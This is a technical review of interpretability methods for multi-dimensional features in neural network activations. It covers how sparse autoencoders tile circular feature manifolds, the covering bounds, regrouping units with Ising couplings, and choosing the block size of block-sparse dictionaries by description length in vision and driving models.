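Agreement between methods is better evidence when the methods make different errors. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in Mistral both by clustering SAE units without labels and by applying PCA to activations from the arithmetic prompts. These methods could still share an error, but both are unlikely to put the days in calendar order by accident.

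### A protocol with null controls

The following procedure combines these methods and includes tests for the most likely errors.

1. Choose the layer, token position, concept values and templates in advance. Use every template with every value, and keep half of the templates for checking.
2. Isolate the feature in two ways that have different weaknesses, such as averaging over templates and reconstructing from a group of SAE units.
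3. To estimate span dimension, report the share of variance for each number of directions instead of a single threshold. Count only directions that reappear in the held-out templates.
4. To estimate intrinsic dimension, project individual activations onto these directions and run a scale analysis. This makes sense only if the feature has enough values and there is a usable window between noise and curvature.
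5. Repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels. Shuffling them across activations tests whether the concept's values matter at all. Exchanging whole values, for instance relabelling every Tuesday as Friday, tests a claimed order.
6. Add a synthetic circle or helix of known size to real activations from texts that don't contain the feature, and check whether the procedure finds the right dimension. Repeat this with smaller shapes until it fails.
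7. Change the activation within the estimated subspace and measure the effect on the model's output. Compare this with random subspaces of the same size and with the remaining directions.

The evidence that the controls work is strongest for steps 5 and 7. For step 5, shuffling the labels in the SMDS study gave much worse fits, although the study tested only the first kind of shuffling. For step 7, Tang and colleagues replaced the part of an activation in a given subspace with the corresponding part from a prompt about another relation. The model switched to the other relation in 58.8% of cases when they used the learned subspace, 2.3% when they used a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% when they used one from an unrelated task. With no replacement, the rate was 2.5%. Tiblias and colleagues found that adding noise to two SMDS directions reduced accuracy on date questions, while adding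 noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

For step 6, the synthetic tests by Engels and colleagues and by Bhattarai and Alhanai are only indirect evidence, because they used entirely artificial activations. Planting a shape in real activations is a harder test, since the other features keep the sizes and correlations they have in the model. An existing SAE has no units for a shape that wasn't in its training data, so methods based on SAEs would need a new one trained on the altered activations, which takes a lot of compute. A planted circle is also independent of all other features, which a real one may not be, so success with planted shapes is best treated as an upper limit on how well the procedure works for real features.

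## What happens when a feature gets too few dimensions

An SAE gives every unit a single direction, so no one unit can represent a feature whose span dimension is 2 or more. The SAE can instead activate several directions together as coordinate axes, or it can tile the manifold, assigning different directions to different parts and activating only one or two at a time. Both methods can reconstruct activations accurately, but tiling splits one feature across many units.

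### Covering a circle one direction at a time

Suppose a feature's contribution is always a point on a circle of radius 1. The dictionary can use only one direction to reconstruct each point, and the error must be at most 0.1. The best reconstruction is the closest point on the line in that direction. If the angle between the point and the line is $\theta$, the error is $\sin\theta$, so a direction works only for points within 5.74° of its line.

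A signed direction, whose coefficient can be positive or negative, covers an arc of 11.48° at each end of its line, so covering the circle takes 16 of them (180/11.48 ≈ 15.7). A non-negative direction, such as a ReLU unit provides, covers only one of the two arcs, so covering the circle takes 32 (360/11.48 ≈ 31.4). If directions can be combined, two perpendicular signed directions would reconstruct every point exactly, as would three non-negative directions spaced 120° apart.

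Reducing the error to 1% raises the counts to 158 and 315. Adding dimensions raises them much faster. The table below keeps the error at 10% and assumes the feature can point anywhere in its subspace. Except for the circle, each value in the middle column is the area of the sphere divided by the area that one direction covers, so the true minimum is higher.

| Span dimension | Signed directions, one at a time | Signed directions, used together |
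|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | At least 200 | 3 |
| 4 | At least 2,300 | 4 |
| 6 | At least 290,000 | 6 |

### The covering bound

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this calculation to dictionaries that can use several directions at once. They prove that the number of directions $N$ satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}, \qquad 1 \le k < d .$$

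Here $t$ is the length of the feature's contribution and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed at any point, so $t/\varepsilon$ is 10 in the circle example. The dictionary may use at most $k$ directions at a time for this feature. The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the feature covers, but not on the error. An early version of the paper calls $d$ the intrinsic dimension, but it assigns $d = 3$ to a helix, so $d$ is the span dimension.

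The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the part of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that subspace has area at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions contains at most $kN^k$ sets of up to $k$ directions, and the regions within $\varepsilon$ of their spans must together cover the feature. So $N^k$ must be at least a constant times $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

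For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if only one direction can be active at a time, by 4 if two can, and by 2 if three can. If six can be active, the exponent would be zero, and six signed directions are enough for any accuracy.

The bound applies only if the feature fills at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace, and a curve in three or more dimensions doesn't. A curve of length $\ell$ can be cut into about $\ell/2\varepsilon$ pieces, each within $\varepsilon$ of its midpoint, so one direction per piece is enough, however many dimensions the curve spans. For the nine-direction curve that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers, the number of directions needed would grow as $1/\varepsilon$, whereas the bound for a feature filling the sphere in nine dimensions grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$. The best-documented manifolds in language models, such as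 the calendar circles and the character count, are curves, so the rapid growth in the table doesn't apply to them.

Dalili and Mahdavi also used synthetic data to test the effect of the limit on active directions. Each activation had 768 coordinates and was the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256. Each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest unit outputs and set the rest to zero, and counted the units that made up 90% of each feature's reconstruction.

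| Active units allowed | Units per 4-dimensional feature | Units per 16-dimensional feature | Variance explained, 16-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.1 | 31.8 | 92.6% |
| 32 | 8.0 | 646.8 | 47.1% |

With a limit of 64 active units, the SAE used about two units per dimension, as it would if it had learned a positive and a negative unit for each axis. With a limit of 32, it still used about two per dimension for the smaller features, but it spread the largest ones over hundreds of units and reconstructed them badly. If the features average about eight dimensions, four of them need more than 30 active units, which is almost the entire smaller limit. In this test, the shortage of active units caused splitting, starting with the features that had the most dimensions.

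### Why an L1 penalty favours tiling

An SAE with enough active units could still tile. Dalili and Mahdavi's second result concerns SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, where the loss is half the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the unit outputs.

Reconstructing a point on the unit circle halfway between two perpendicular axes takes an output of 0.71 on each axis, for a total of 1.41. A single direction aligned with the point takes an output of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the best outputs for each case, the loss is 0.131 with the axes and 0.095 with the aligned direction. Averaged over the circle, the L1 norm of the outputs for exact reconstruction is 1.27 times as large with the axes as with a direction aligned to each point. For a feature that fills a sphere in six-dimensional space, the factor is 2.04.

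Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any other direction in the feature's subspace to a complete set of axes lowers the average loss. If the dictionary size is fixed and the spare units are copies of the axes, rotating one copy even slightly towards the diagonal also lowers the loss. A dictionary that contains the true axes is therefore not even a local minimum of the loss.

The theorem assumes a single feature of constant length $t$, with no noise and every direction equally likely. The penalty $\lambda$ must be below $t/\sqrt d$, and the outputs must be optimal for each input, which a trained encoder may be unable to achieve. The theorem shows only how the loss starts to fall, not where training ends. The first version of the paper went further, stating that these descent directions drive any trained dictionary into the exponential regime. The current version makes weaker claims, noting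 that the L1 result doesn't show that TopK training must split features, and that the covering bound applies only when fewer than $d$ directions can be active.

An L1 penalty can also make part of a feature disappear. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an activation that combines one stable direction with random variation of typical length $b$ spread over $m$ other directions. The dictionary contains all the right axes. Because the penalty sets small outputs to zero, the recovered share of the variation is at most

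$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{2b} .$$

If $\lambda$ is half of $b$, this share is at most 48% for 16 directions, 5% for 64 and 0.3% for 144. The same penalty would leave 56% of the squared length of a single direction of length $b$. Their loss omits the factor of ½, so $\lambda$ is not on the same scale as in the circle example. The calculation doesn't allow the dictionary to add tiles, which would recover some of the lost variation but use more units.

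### Global capture, local tiling and dilution

These results describe idealised dictionaries. To find out what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish global capture from local tiling. An SAE captures a manifold globally if a fixed group of directions, no larger than the manifold's span dimension, reconstructs every point on it. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, each unit fires on its own region and the regions hardly overlap. In dilution, several redundant units fire on each region, and the set of active units changes gradually along the manifold.

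Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible in principle. If some group of $s$ directions spans the manifold's subspace and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine above $1/(2s-1)$, an ideal sparse decoder will use that group. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a feature that needs six directions. A dictionary that already tiles a circle far exceeds the limit. With 16 evenly spaced directions, for example, neighbours have a cosine of 0.98. The theorem does not establish that training produces a dictionary that meets the condition.

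In a first experiment, TopK SAEs were trained on synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation had 128 coordinates and combined four of these manifolds, and each SAE had 512 units. The outcome depended on the number of active units, which ranged from 3 to 25. With very few, the SAE shattered the manifolds. With an intermediate number, compact groups of directions captured them, and with many, redundant units diluted them. Capture was best at about four active units, even though the four manifolds in an activation together need about ten directions, or two to three each on average. With 8 to 16 active units, the groups were easiest to identify by checking which units fired together. The best setting therefore depends on whether the aim is compact reconstruction or clear grouping.

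The main test used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that varied one quantity, such as a temperature, an age, a year or a colour. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 units. For each quantity, they selected units one at a time, choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the selected units reconstructed the manifold. On average, the reconstruction levelled off only after the number of selected units was well above the manifold's span dimension. The SAEs had therefore not captured these manifolds compactly, and Bhalla and colleagues place the result in the diluted regime, where the number of units is often about ten times the span dimension.

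Individual units covered limited, overlapping stretches of each manifold. Among the units for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Units for weekdays each responded mainly to a single day. The result is an average over quantities and SAE types, so an SAE may still capture a particular manifold compactly, but it is the most direct evidence that SAEs split multi-dimensional features in a language model.

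Other measurements suggest the splitting is moderate. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar directions in published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B and counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of each group's variance. The median group had 2.2 times as many directions as components in GPT-2 and 1.7 times as many in Mistral-7B. Some of that excess comes from the 80% threshold, since ten unrelated directions of equal variance would give a ratio of 1.25. But grouping by similarity separates directions on opposite sides of a manifold, so these ratios could understate the splitting.

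### When tiling displaces rare features

Extra tiles do little harm if a dictionary has units to spare. But a unit that refines a common manifold isn't available for a rare feature, and Michaud and colleagues model this competition. If feature $i$ is active in a share $p_i$ of activations and gets $n_i$ of the $N$ units, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

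where $L_i(n)$ is the loss on feature $i$ with $n$ units. The formula assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that no unit serves two features.

A feature with one fixed value needs one unit, and further units don't help. If all features are like this, the SAE learns them in order of frequency. On a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually with the number of units $n$, as $n^{-\beta}$. If the manifold is active in a fraction $p$ of activations, the next unit reduces the total loss by about $p\,\beta\, n^{-\beta-1}$. Suppose a manifold is active in 1% of activations and has 100 units and $\beta = 0.05$. Adding another unit to it reduces the loss by about as much as learning a new feature that appears in four activations per million, so the SAE should add that unit before it learns any rarer feature.

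Across a whole dictionary, the outcome depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the number of units, $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a dictionary with ten times as many units would learn only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, and each of the others had one fixed value. A dictionary of 100 million units learned only 3 million features because the other 97 million units were used for the manifold.

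To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on individual shapes. On spheres of six to eight dimensions with a fixed radius, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 units. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about $2d$ units, which is enough for a positive and a negative unit on each axis. They consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause a problem in practice, since real features also vary in strength.

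The encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU unit that fires when the activation extends more than 0.98 along its direction covers 11.5° to either side on a circle of radius 1 and 61° on a circle of radius 2. On a circle of radius 0.5 it never fires, so it can't pick out the same narrow range of angles at every strength. The L1 instability theorem doesn't include this limitation because it assumes the best possible outputs. The limitation should affect TopK SAEs less, because they choose the units with the largest outputs, and scaling an activation hardly changes the order of those outputs. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU units, which have a fixed or learned threshold, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

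The value of $\alpha$ is even less certain. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the units' firing frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues think this suggests an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which is outside the range the model assumes. Splitting would also distort these frequencies, because each tile fires less often than the feature it belongs to.

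They also looked for tiling directly. If thousands of units covered one low-dimensional manifold, most of them would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Few units in the Gemma Scope SAEs did this. In some of these SAEs, 10 to 100 units had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. An SAE for an image classifier had many more near-duplicates, which could be tiles or simple copies.

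This is good evidence against extreme tiling in the Gemma SAEs, but it can't reveal coarse splitting. For example, seven directions spaced evenly around a circle, one for each weekday, have a cosine of only 0.62 with their neighbours. The available evidence therefore suggests that SAEs split many features into several or perhaps dozens of units, but it doesn't show that a few manifolds take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues leave that possibility open.

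### What a reader of explanations sees

Researchers usually interpret an SAE by giving each unit a short label based on the texts that activate it. A tile's label describes only its own part of the manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, shows one unit at the cold end of a temperature manifold labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another at the hot end with a label about extreme heat and its effects on activities. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the model represents temperature as a continuous quantity.

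Counting labels also overstates the number of features. A reader who treats units as features would count the tiled circle as 32 concepts, or perhaps 60 with a larger dictionary. The tiles vary between SAEs too. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between the directions of different SAEs for the same Llama layer, but strong agreement in how the SAEs responded to points on one manifold. Two sets of labels can therefore look quite different while describing the same variable.

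Ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution to test its role in the model, has a similar problem. If each of 32 units covers its own arc of a circle, removing one affects only about 3% of the points. Removing several units may not be enough either. In three types of SAE trained on GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the main units for families of words such as weekdays, countries and colours. In 25% to 30% of the cases they scored, all of a family's main units were inactive while another unit supplied much of the signal, although the rate varied widely between training runs. Removing the main units would change nothing in those cases, so a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

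Separate labels also lose the order of the values. A list of units for Monday, Thursday and Saturday doesn't show which days are close together in the model. Adding one unit's direction is also a poor way to move between days. If the days lie on a circle of radius 1, adding a Thursday vector of length 1 to the point for Wednesday gives a point whose direction is halfway between the two days, but whose distance from the centre is 1.8. The model may never have produced an activation like that. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering a model through single SAE units often works badly.

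An SAE unit labelled as a complex behaviour may instead respond to a simple cue that accompanies it. Ma and colleagues examined units that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier researchers had interpreted as reasoning features. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, 45% to 90% of these units fired when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. We would expect this if the SAE kept a stable cue and suppressed more varied structure. But they didn't measure the dimension of reasoning in these models, so the experiment doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused the result.

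### Reassembling groups of directions

A common reply to these problems is that splitting doesn't destroy information. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, its units together must still represent the manifold, and an analyst can group them afterwards. Engels and colleagues, for example, found their calendar circles by clustering units with similar directions.

Similarity of direction isn't a reliable guide, however. Units that serve as axes for one manifold can be perpendicular, and tiles on opposite sides of a circle can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group units by when they fire. They set $s_i$ to 1 if unit $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

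$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often unit $i$ fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct dependence between units $i$ and $j$ after accounting for the other units. Units that capture a manifold together fire at the same time and have positive couplings. Tiles that exclude each other have negative couplings, and diluted groups have a mixture. The method searches for groups with strong couplings of either sign, then uses PCA to check that each group's outputs have few dimensions.

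On the synthetic data, this recovered the correct groups and the shapes of the manifolds, even for some SAEs that had not captured them compactly. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine units, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and the rate at which one unit fires when another does separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine between directions and the correlation between outputs did not separate them clearly. This was an easy test, because the researchers had used labels to choose the units and there were only three groups.

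Bhalla and colleagues then searched a whole SAE with 32,768 units without using labels. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. These examples show that the method can work on a real dictionary, but the paper gives no rate of recovery for the nine quantities it studied, so it is unclear how often it works. The researchers call reassembly "possible but unreliable", because many units respond to more than one thing and blur the boundaries between groups.

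Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2 roughly measure how widely the information is spread. For each family of words, such as the weekdays, they chose up to six units that detected the family, then used those units' outputs to predict which member was present. Across ten families, the best ordinary SAE reached 68.9% accuracy. With up to 24 units, accuracy rose to 86.7%. They considered only units that fired on at least half of a family's examples, which excludes the narrowest tiles, so a better grouping might give higher accuracy. However, they used labels to know which family to look for, and these would not be available in an unsupervised search.

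For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared three ways to view the manifold once a group of units has been found: the units' outputs, the partial reconstruction from the group, and the projection of the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's directions. The projection showed the continuous shape most faithfully. It restores variation that the encoder had removed, but it also includes any other feature that overlaps with the subspace. Goodfire reports clear successes with the grouping method but doubts that processing SAE directions afterwards is the most efficient approach, and is developing dictionaries designed to find manifolds directly.

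## Choosing one block size for a whole dictionary

A block dictionary gives each unit, or block, several directions, so one block can represent a whole circle or helix instead of many units each covering a part of it. Most give every block the same number of directions, which the researcher has to choose before training. Almost all the evidence on how to choose it comes from synthetic data and vision models.

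### How training works

Fel and colleagues start from the additive model and assume that each feature manifold lies in a linear subspace with $b$ dimensions. A point in block $g$ then has $b$ coordinates, $z_g$. Suppose each block is active with probability $\pi$, and its coordinates are then equally likely to fall anywhere in a $b$-dimensional ball $B_R$ of radius $R$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, the most probable code for an activation $x$ minimises

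$$\tfrac12 \Bigl\|x - \sum_g z_g D_g\Bigr\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right).$$

The penalty applies to each active block as a whole, whereas an L1 penalty applies to every coordinate and therefore encourages tiling.

Finding the exact minimum would require comparing too many combinations of blocks. The dictionary instead computes coordinates for every block and keeps the blocks with the largest norms, meaning the longest coordinate vectors. A rule based on single coordinates would depend on the choice of axes inside the block, which is arbitrary. For example, rotating the axes could change a point's coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0) without moving the point, while the norm would stay at 5. The coordinates can also be negative, because passing each of two perpendicular coordinates through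 a ReLU would restrict the block to a quarter of a circle.

Fel and colleagues call such dictionaries block-sparse featurizers and train three variants.

| Variant | How it computes a block's coordinates | Which blocks stay active |
|---|---|---|
| Free ("vanilla") | With a separately learned linear encoder | The $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
| Orthonormal ("Grassmannian") | By projecting the activation onto the block's own directions and multiplying by one learned constant | The $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
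| Group lasso | With a separately learned linear encoder, followed by shrinkage | Every block whose norm exceeds its learned threshold |

In the orthonormal variant, the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1. Training gradually disturbs these properties, so the procedure restores them every 20 steps. The group-lasso variant shortens every block's coordinate vector by a threshold $\theta$, or sets it to zero if its norm is below $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the coordinates (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2).

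All three variants minimise the squared reconstruction error, and the group lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the block norms. Another term trains the blocks that narrowly missed selection to reconstruct what the selected blocks did not.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested the variants on synthetic activations with 128 coordinates. Each activation was the sum of four features from a set of 128. Half the features in the set were line segments, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed on its own. The SAE could use its best-fitting directions, up to the number of dimensions the feature spans. The table also includes two other kinds of dictionary with multi-dimensional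 units, before and after repairs.

| Method | Average $R^2$ per feature | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three block dictionaries | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

A method that already knew the true subspaces of the active features reached 0.99.

SMixAE, a dictionary designed for language models, passes each activation through a linear layer and a ReLU-like function, then compresses the result into a few coordinates per unit. It selects units across a batch of activations. Fel and colleagues removed the ReLU-like function so that coordinates could be positive or negative, and they selected units by norm separately for each activation.

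The mixture of factor analyzers, which Shafran and colleagues applied to language models, has a more basic problem, because it assumes that each activation comes from a single region. When several regions are plausible, it returns a weighted average of their reconstructions. Suppose one active feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1). The activation is their sum, (1, 1), but every weighted average of the two lies on the line between them, and the closest to the activation is (0.5, 0.5). The fix is to keep the learned subspaces, select several for each activation, and fit their contributions jointly by least squares. Fel and colleagues describe this as a heuristic, because it drops the single-region assumption under which the mixture learned those subspaces.

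These synthetic activations were noise-free sums of manifolds in small subspaces, exactly as block dictionaries assume. The test therefore shows that training can find such subspaces when they exist, but not that real activations contain them. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings. For the free variant, the best settings were 256 blocks of size 4 with four blocks active, matching the true number of active features.

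*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports weaker results on similar data. Orthonormal blocks of size 3, the largest span dimension in the data, reached an average $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE. Some features were split between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold. Each feature occupied a single block in at least one of ten training runs with different random seeds, so none was impossible to capture in one block. Halving or doubling the number of blocks didn't stop the splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split.

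The paper proposes a selection rule that skips a block if it overlaps too much with one already selected. On data with correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. A feature can therefore be split across blocks even when the blocks are large enough to hold it.

### Why reconstruction error can't choose the size

A dictionary with blocks of size 4 can match one with blocks of size 3 by leaving one direction in each block unused. The lowest achievable error therefore can't rise as blocks grow, provided the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay the same. In the extreme case, a single block with as many directions as the activation has coordinates reconstructs every activation perfectly but doesn't separate the features.

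Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, improved steadily with the block size, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks. To choose among dictionaries, they needed a measure that also counts how much information it takes to describe what each dictionary does.

### The description length formula

Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. If a dictionary matches the structure of the activations, the message should be short. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, Fel and colleagues add up four costs:

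$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{L(D)}{N} .$$

The four terms are the numbers of bits needed to encode which blocks are active, their coordinates $z$, the residual $r$ that the blocks fail to reconstruct, and the dictionary $D$ itself, whose bits are shared among $N$ activations. The permitted error $\delta$ sets the precision of the coordinates and the residual. Because the message includes the residual, every dictionary reaches the same accuracy, but a poor one needs more bits.

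Naming the active blocks takes fewer bits than naming each active direction separately. Suppose 16 of 4,096 blocks are active and each has size 4. There are $\binom{4096}{16}$ possible selections, so naming one takes about 148 bits. An SAE with the same total of 16,384 directions, 64 of them active, needs $\log_2\binom{16384}{64}$, or about 600 bits.

That comparison assumes that each feature needs all four directions of its block. If each needed only three, the SAE could activate 48 directions, and identifying them would take 469 bits. If every feature were a straight line, 16 directions would be enough, and identifying them would take 180 bits, close to the number needed for the blocks.

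The coordinates cost more when they vary more. If block $g$ is active in a share $p_g$ of activations and its coordinates have variance $\sigma_{gj}^2$ along direction $j$ when it is active, then

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \tfrac12 \log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\right).$$

The residual has the same formula, with its variances along its own principal directions and no factor $p_g$, because the message always includes it.

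The best block size depends on the feature and on how much variance the rest of the dictionary leaves in the residual. Suppose a block is active on 1% of activations, and its next direction has a variance of $5\delta$ on those activations. Including that direction takes an average of 0.013 bits per activation. Leaving it out adds variance to the residual, which takes 0.035 bits to encode if the residual has no other variance in that direction, so the block should include it. But if other features already leave a variance of $4\delta$ there, leaving it out adds only 0.007 bits, and the block should omit it.

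The dictionary is usually a small part of the total. A block of $b$ directions in 768 coordinates has $b(768-b)$ free parameters, and the formula assigns $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits to each. With 4,096 blocks of size 4 and 100 million activations, the dictionary adds about 1.7 bits per activation.

### The sweep on DINOv3

The formula does not determine the permitted error, so it has to be chosen separately. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers trained on the originals. Image classification and segmentation, which labels each part of an image, were almost unaffected until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore compared description lengths mainly at a permitted error of 20% of the variance, and also at 10%, 5% and 1%.

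These floors may be too lenient for dictionaries. Rounding spreads small errors over all coordinates, while a dictionary can omit an entire rare feature and still reach the same $R^2$. The tasks tested might not depend on that feature, but others could.

The sweep used activations from DINOv3's final layer. Each activation has 768 coordinates and represents one image patch. The sweep covered nine block sizes from 1 to 32, four block counts from 4,096 to 32,768, and four counts of active blocks (8, 16, 32 and 64). Fel and colleagues excluded dictionaries with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coordinates, which left 96 combinations for each variant.

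| Variant | Block size with the shortest description |
|---|---|
| Orthonormal | 2 to 4, usually about 3 |
| Free | 1 to 3 |
| Group lasso | Larger blocks did comparatively well, but with a bigger residual |

For the orthonormal variant, blocks gave a shorter description than single directions at every tested number of total and active blocks. Blocks had a less consistent advantage in the free variant, whose range includes a block size of 1. Because the curves are shallow near their lowest points and the tested sizes are far apart, Fel and colleagues rely on the general result that moderately sized blocks beat single directions, not on an exact size.

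Each minimum falls where the smaller residual from larger blocks balances the bits needed to encode their extra coordinates. The large saving in the naming example doesn't affect its position, because each curve fixes the number of blocks and active blocks, so naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every size. Fixing these numbers also means that a dictionary of size-4 blocks is compared with an SAE that has a quarter as many directions and a quarter as many active coordinates. The curves therefore don't directly show whether blocks also do better at an equal number of active coordinates.

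The best block size also fell as the number of blocks grew. Fel and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. The features in DINOv3 are the same in every run, so if this is happening, the best size partly reflects the number of blocks. The limit on total directions also narrowed the search.

| Number of blocks | Largest block size tested |
|---|---|
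| 4,096 | 32 |
| 8,192 | 16 |
| 16,384 | 8 |
| 32,768 | 4 |

In the widest dictionary, a best size above 4 could not have appeared.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tried many configurations on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and settled on blocks of size 3 for both. Most features in these models were still split among several blocks, so the researchers had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect.

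### The sweep on driving world models

A driving world model predicts how a traffic scene will develop and plans the vehicle's actions. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the description length formula to the middle layers of three such models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. Their dictionaries let a block contribute to neighbouring image positions, and they use the reconstruction error to correct the choice of active blocks once.

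The comparison covered block sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32, always with 1,024 blocks and 64 active. Size 4 gave the shortest description in all three models at every permitted error from 1% to 20%. It also did so in 216 further comparisons that varied assumptions such as how much storage the dictionary needs.

Size 4 was the smallest size tested, however, so the result doesn't show whether 1, 2 or 3 would have been better. The largest blocks were also at a severe disadvantage. With 64 active blocks of size 32, a dictionary uses 2,048 coordinates to describe a DriveLaW activation, which itself has only 2,048. The sweep is good evidence against very large blocks but provides little evidence about sizes 1 to 4, where the DINOv3 results fall.

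Bigger blocks again gave lower reconstruction error. In DriveWAM and SimWAM, reconstruction improved beyond size 4, while in DriveLaW it was best at 16 and worse at 32. A size-32 dictionary could in principle reproduce a size-16 one, so incomplete training probably explains the decline. Each dictionary received only 2,400 training updates, with one random seed.

### How much of a block a feature uses

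A block may not use all of its directions. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of each block's coordinates, a soft count of the directions in use. The average levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 directions. They conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are roughly three-dimensional on average.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, add that blocks of size 16 rarely had a stable rank above 4. A few extreme blocks are therefore unlikely to distort the average. They find the number unsurprising, since images are projections of a three-dimensional world, but they don't consider it a final answer.

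A stable rank near 3 agrees with the best block size of 2 to 4, but it doesn't establish that the features are three-dimensional, because one dominant direction can keep the stable rank low even when there are many weaker ones. Fel and colleagues also measured the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. For blocks of size 16 in the free and orthonormal dictionaries, the effective rank was about 60% to 66% of the block size, or roughly 10, while the stable rank of the same blocks was about 3.

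For example, a block might have one direction with variance 1 and fifteen with variance 0.133 each. Its stable rank is 3 and its effective rank is 11.5. Replacing it with a block of size 3 would keep only 42% of the variance. The weaker directions may belong to the same concept as the strongest one or to other concepts merged into the block, and neither measure distinguishes these cases.

The training method also changes the effective rank. On activations from the same layer, the group lasso gave blocks of size 16 an effective rank of about 17% of the block size, or fewer than 3 directions. Shrinkage concentrates each block on its strongest directions, so the low rank reflects the method as well as the features.

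Fel and colleagues give a real example of the gap between stable rank and span dimension. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. An orthonormal block of size 16 responded to all orientations, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the orientation changed. This loop has intrinsic dimension 1, but it combines several frequencies, each in its own plane.

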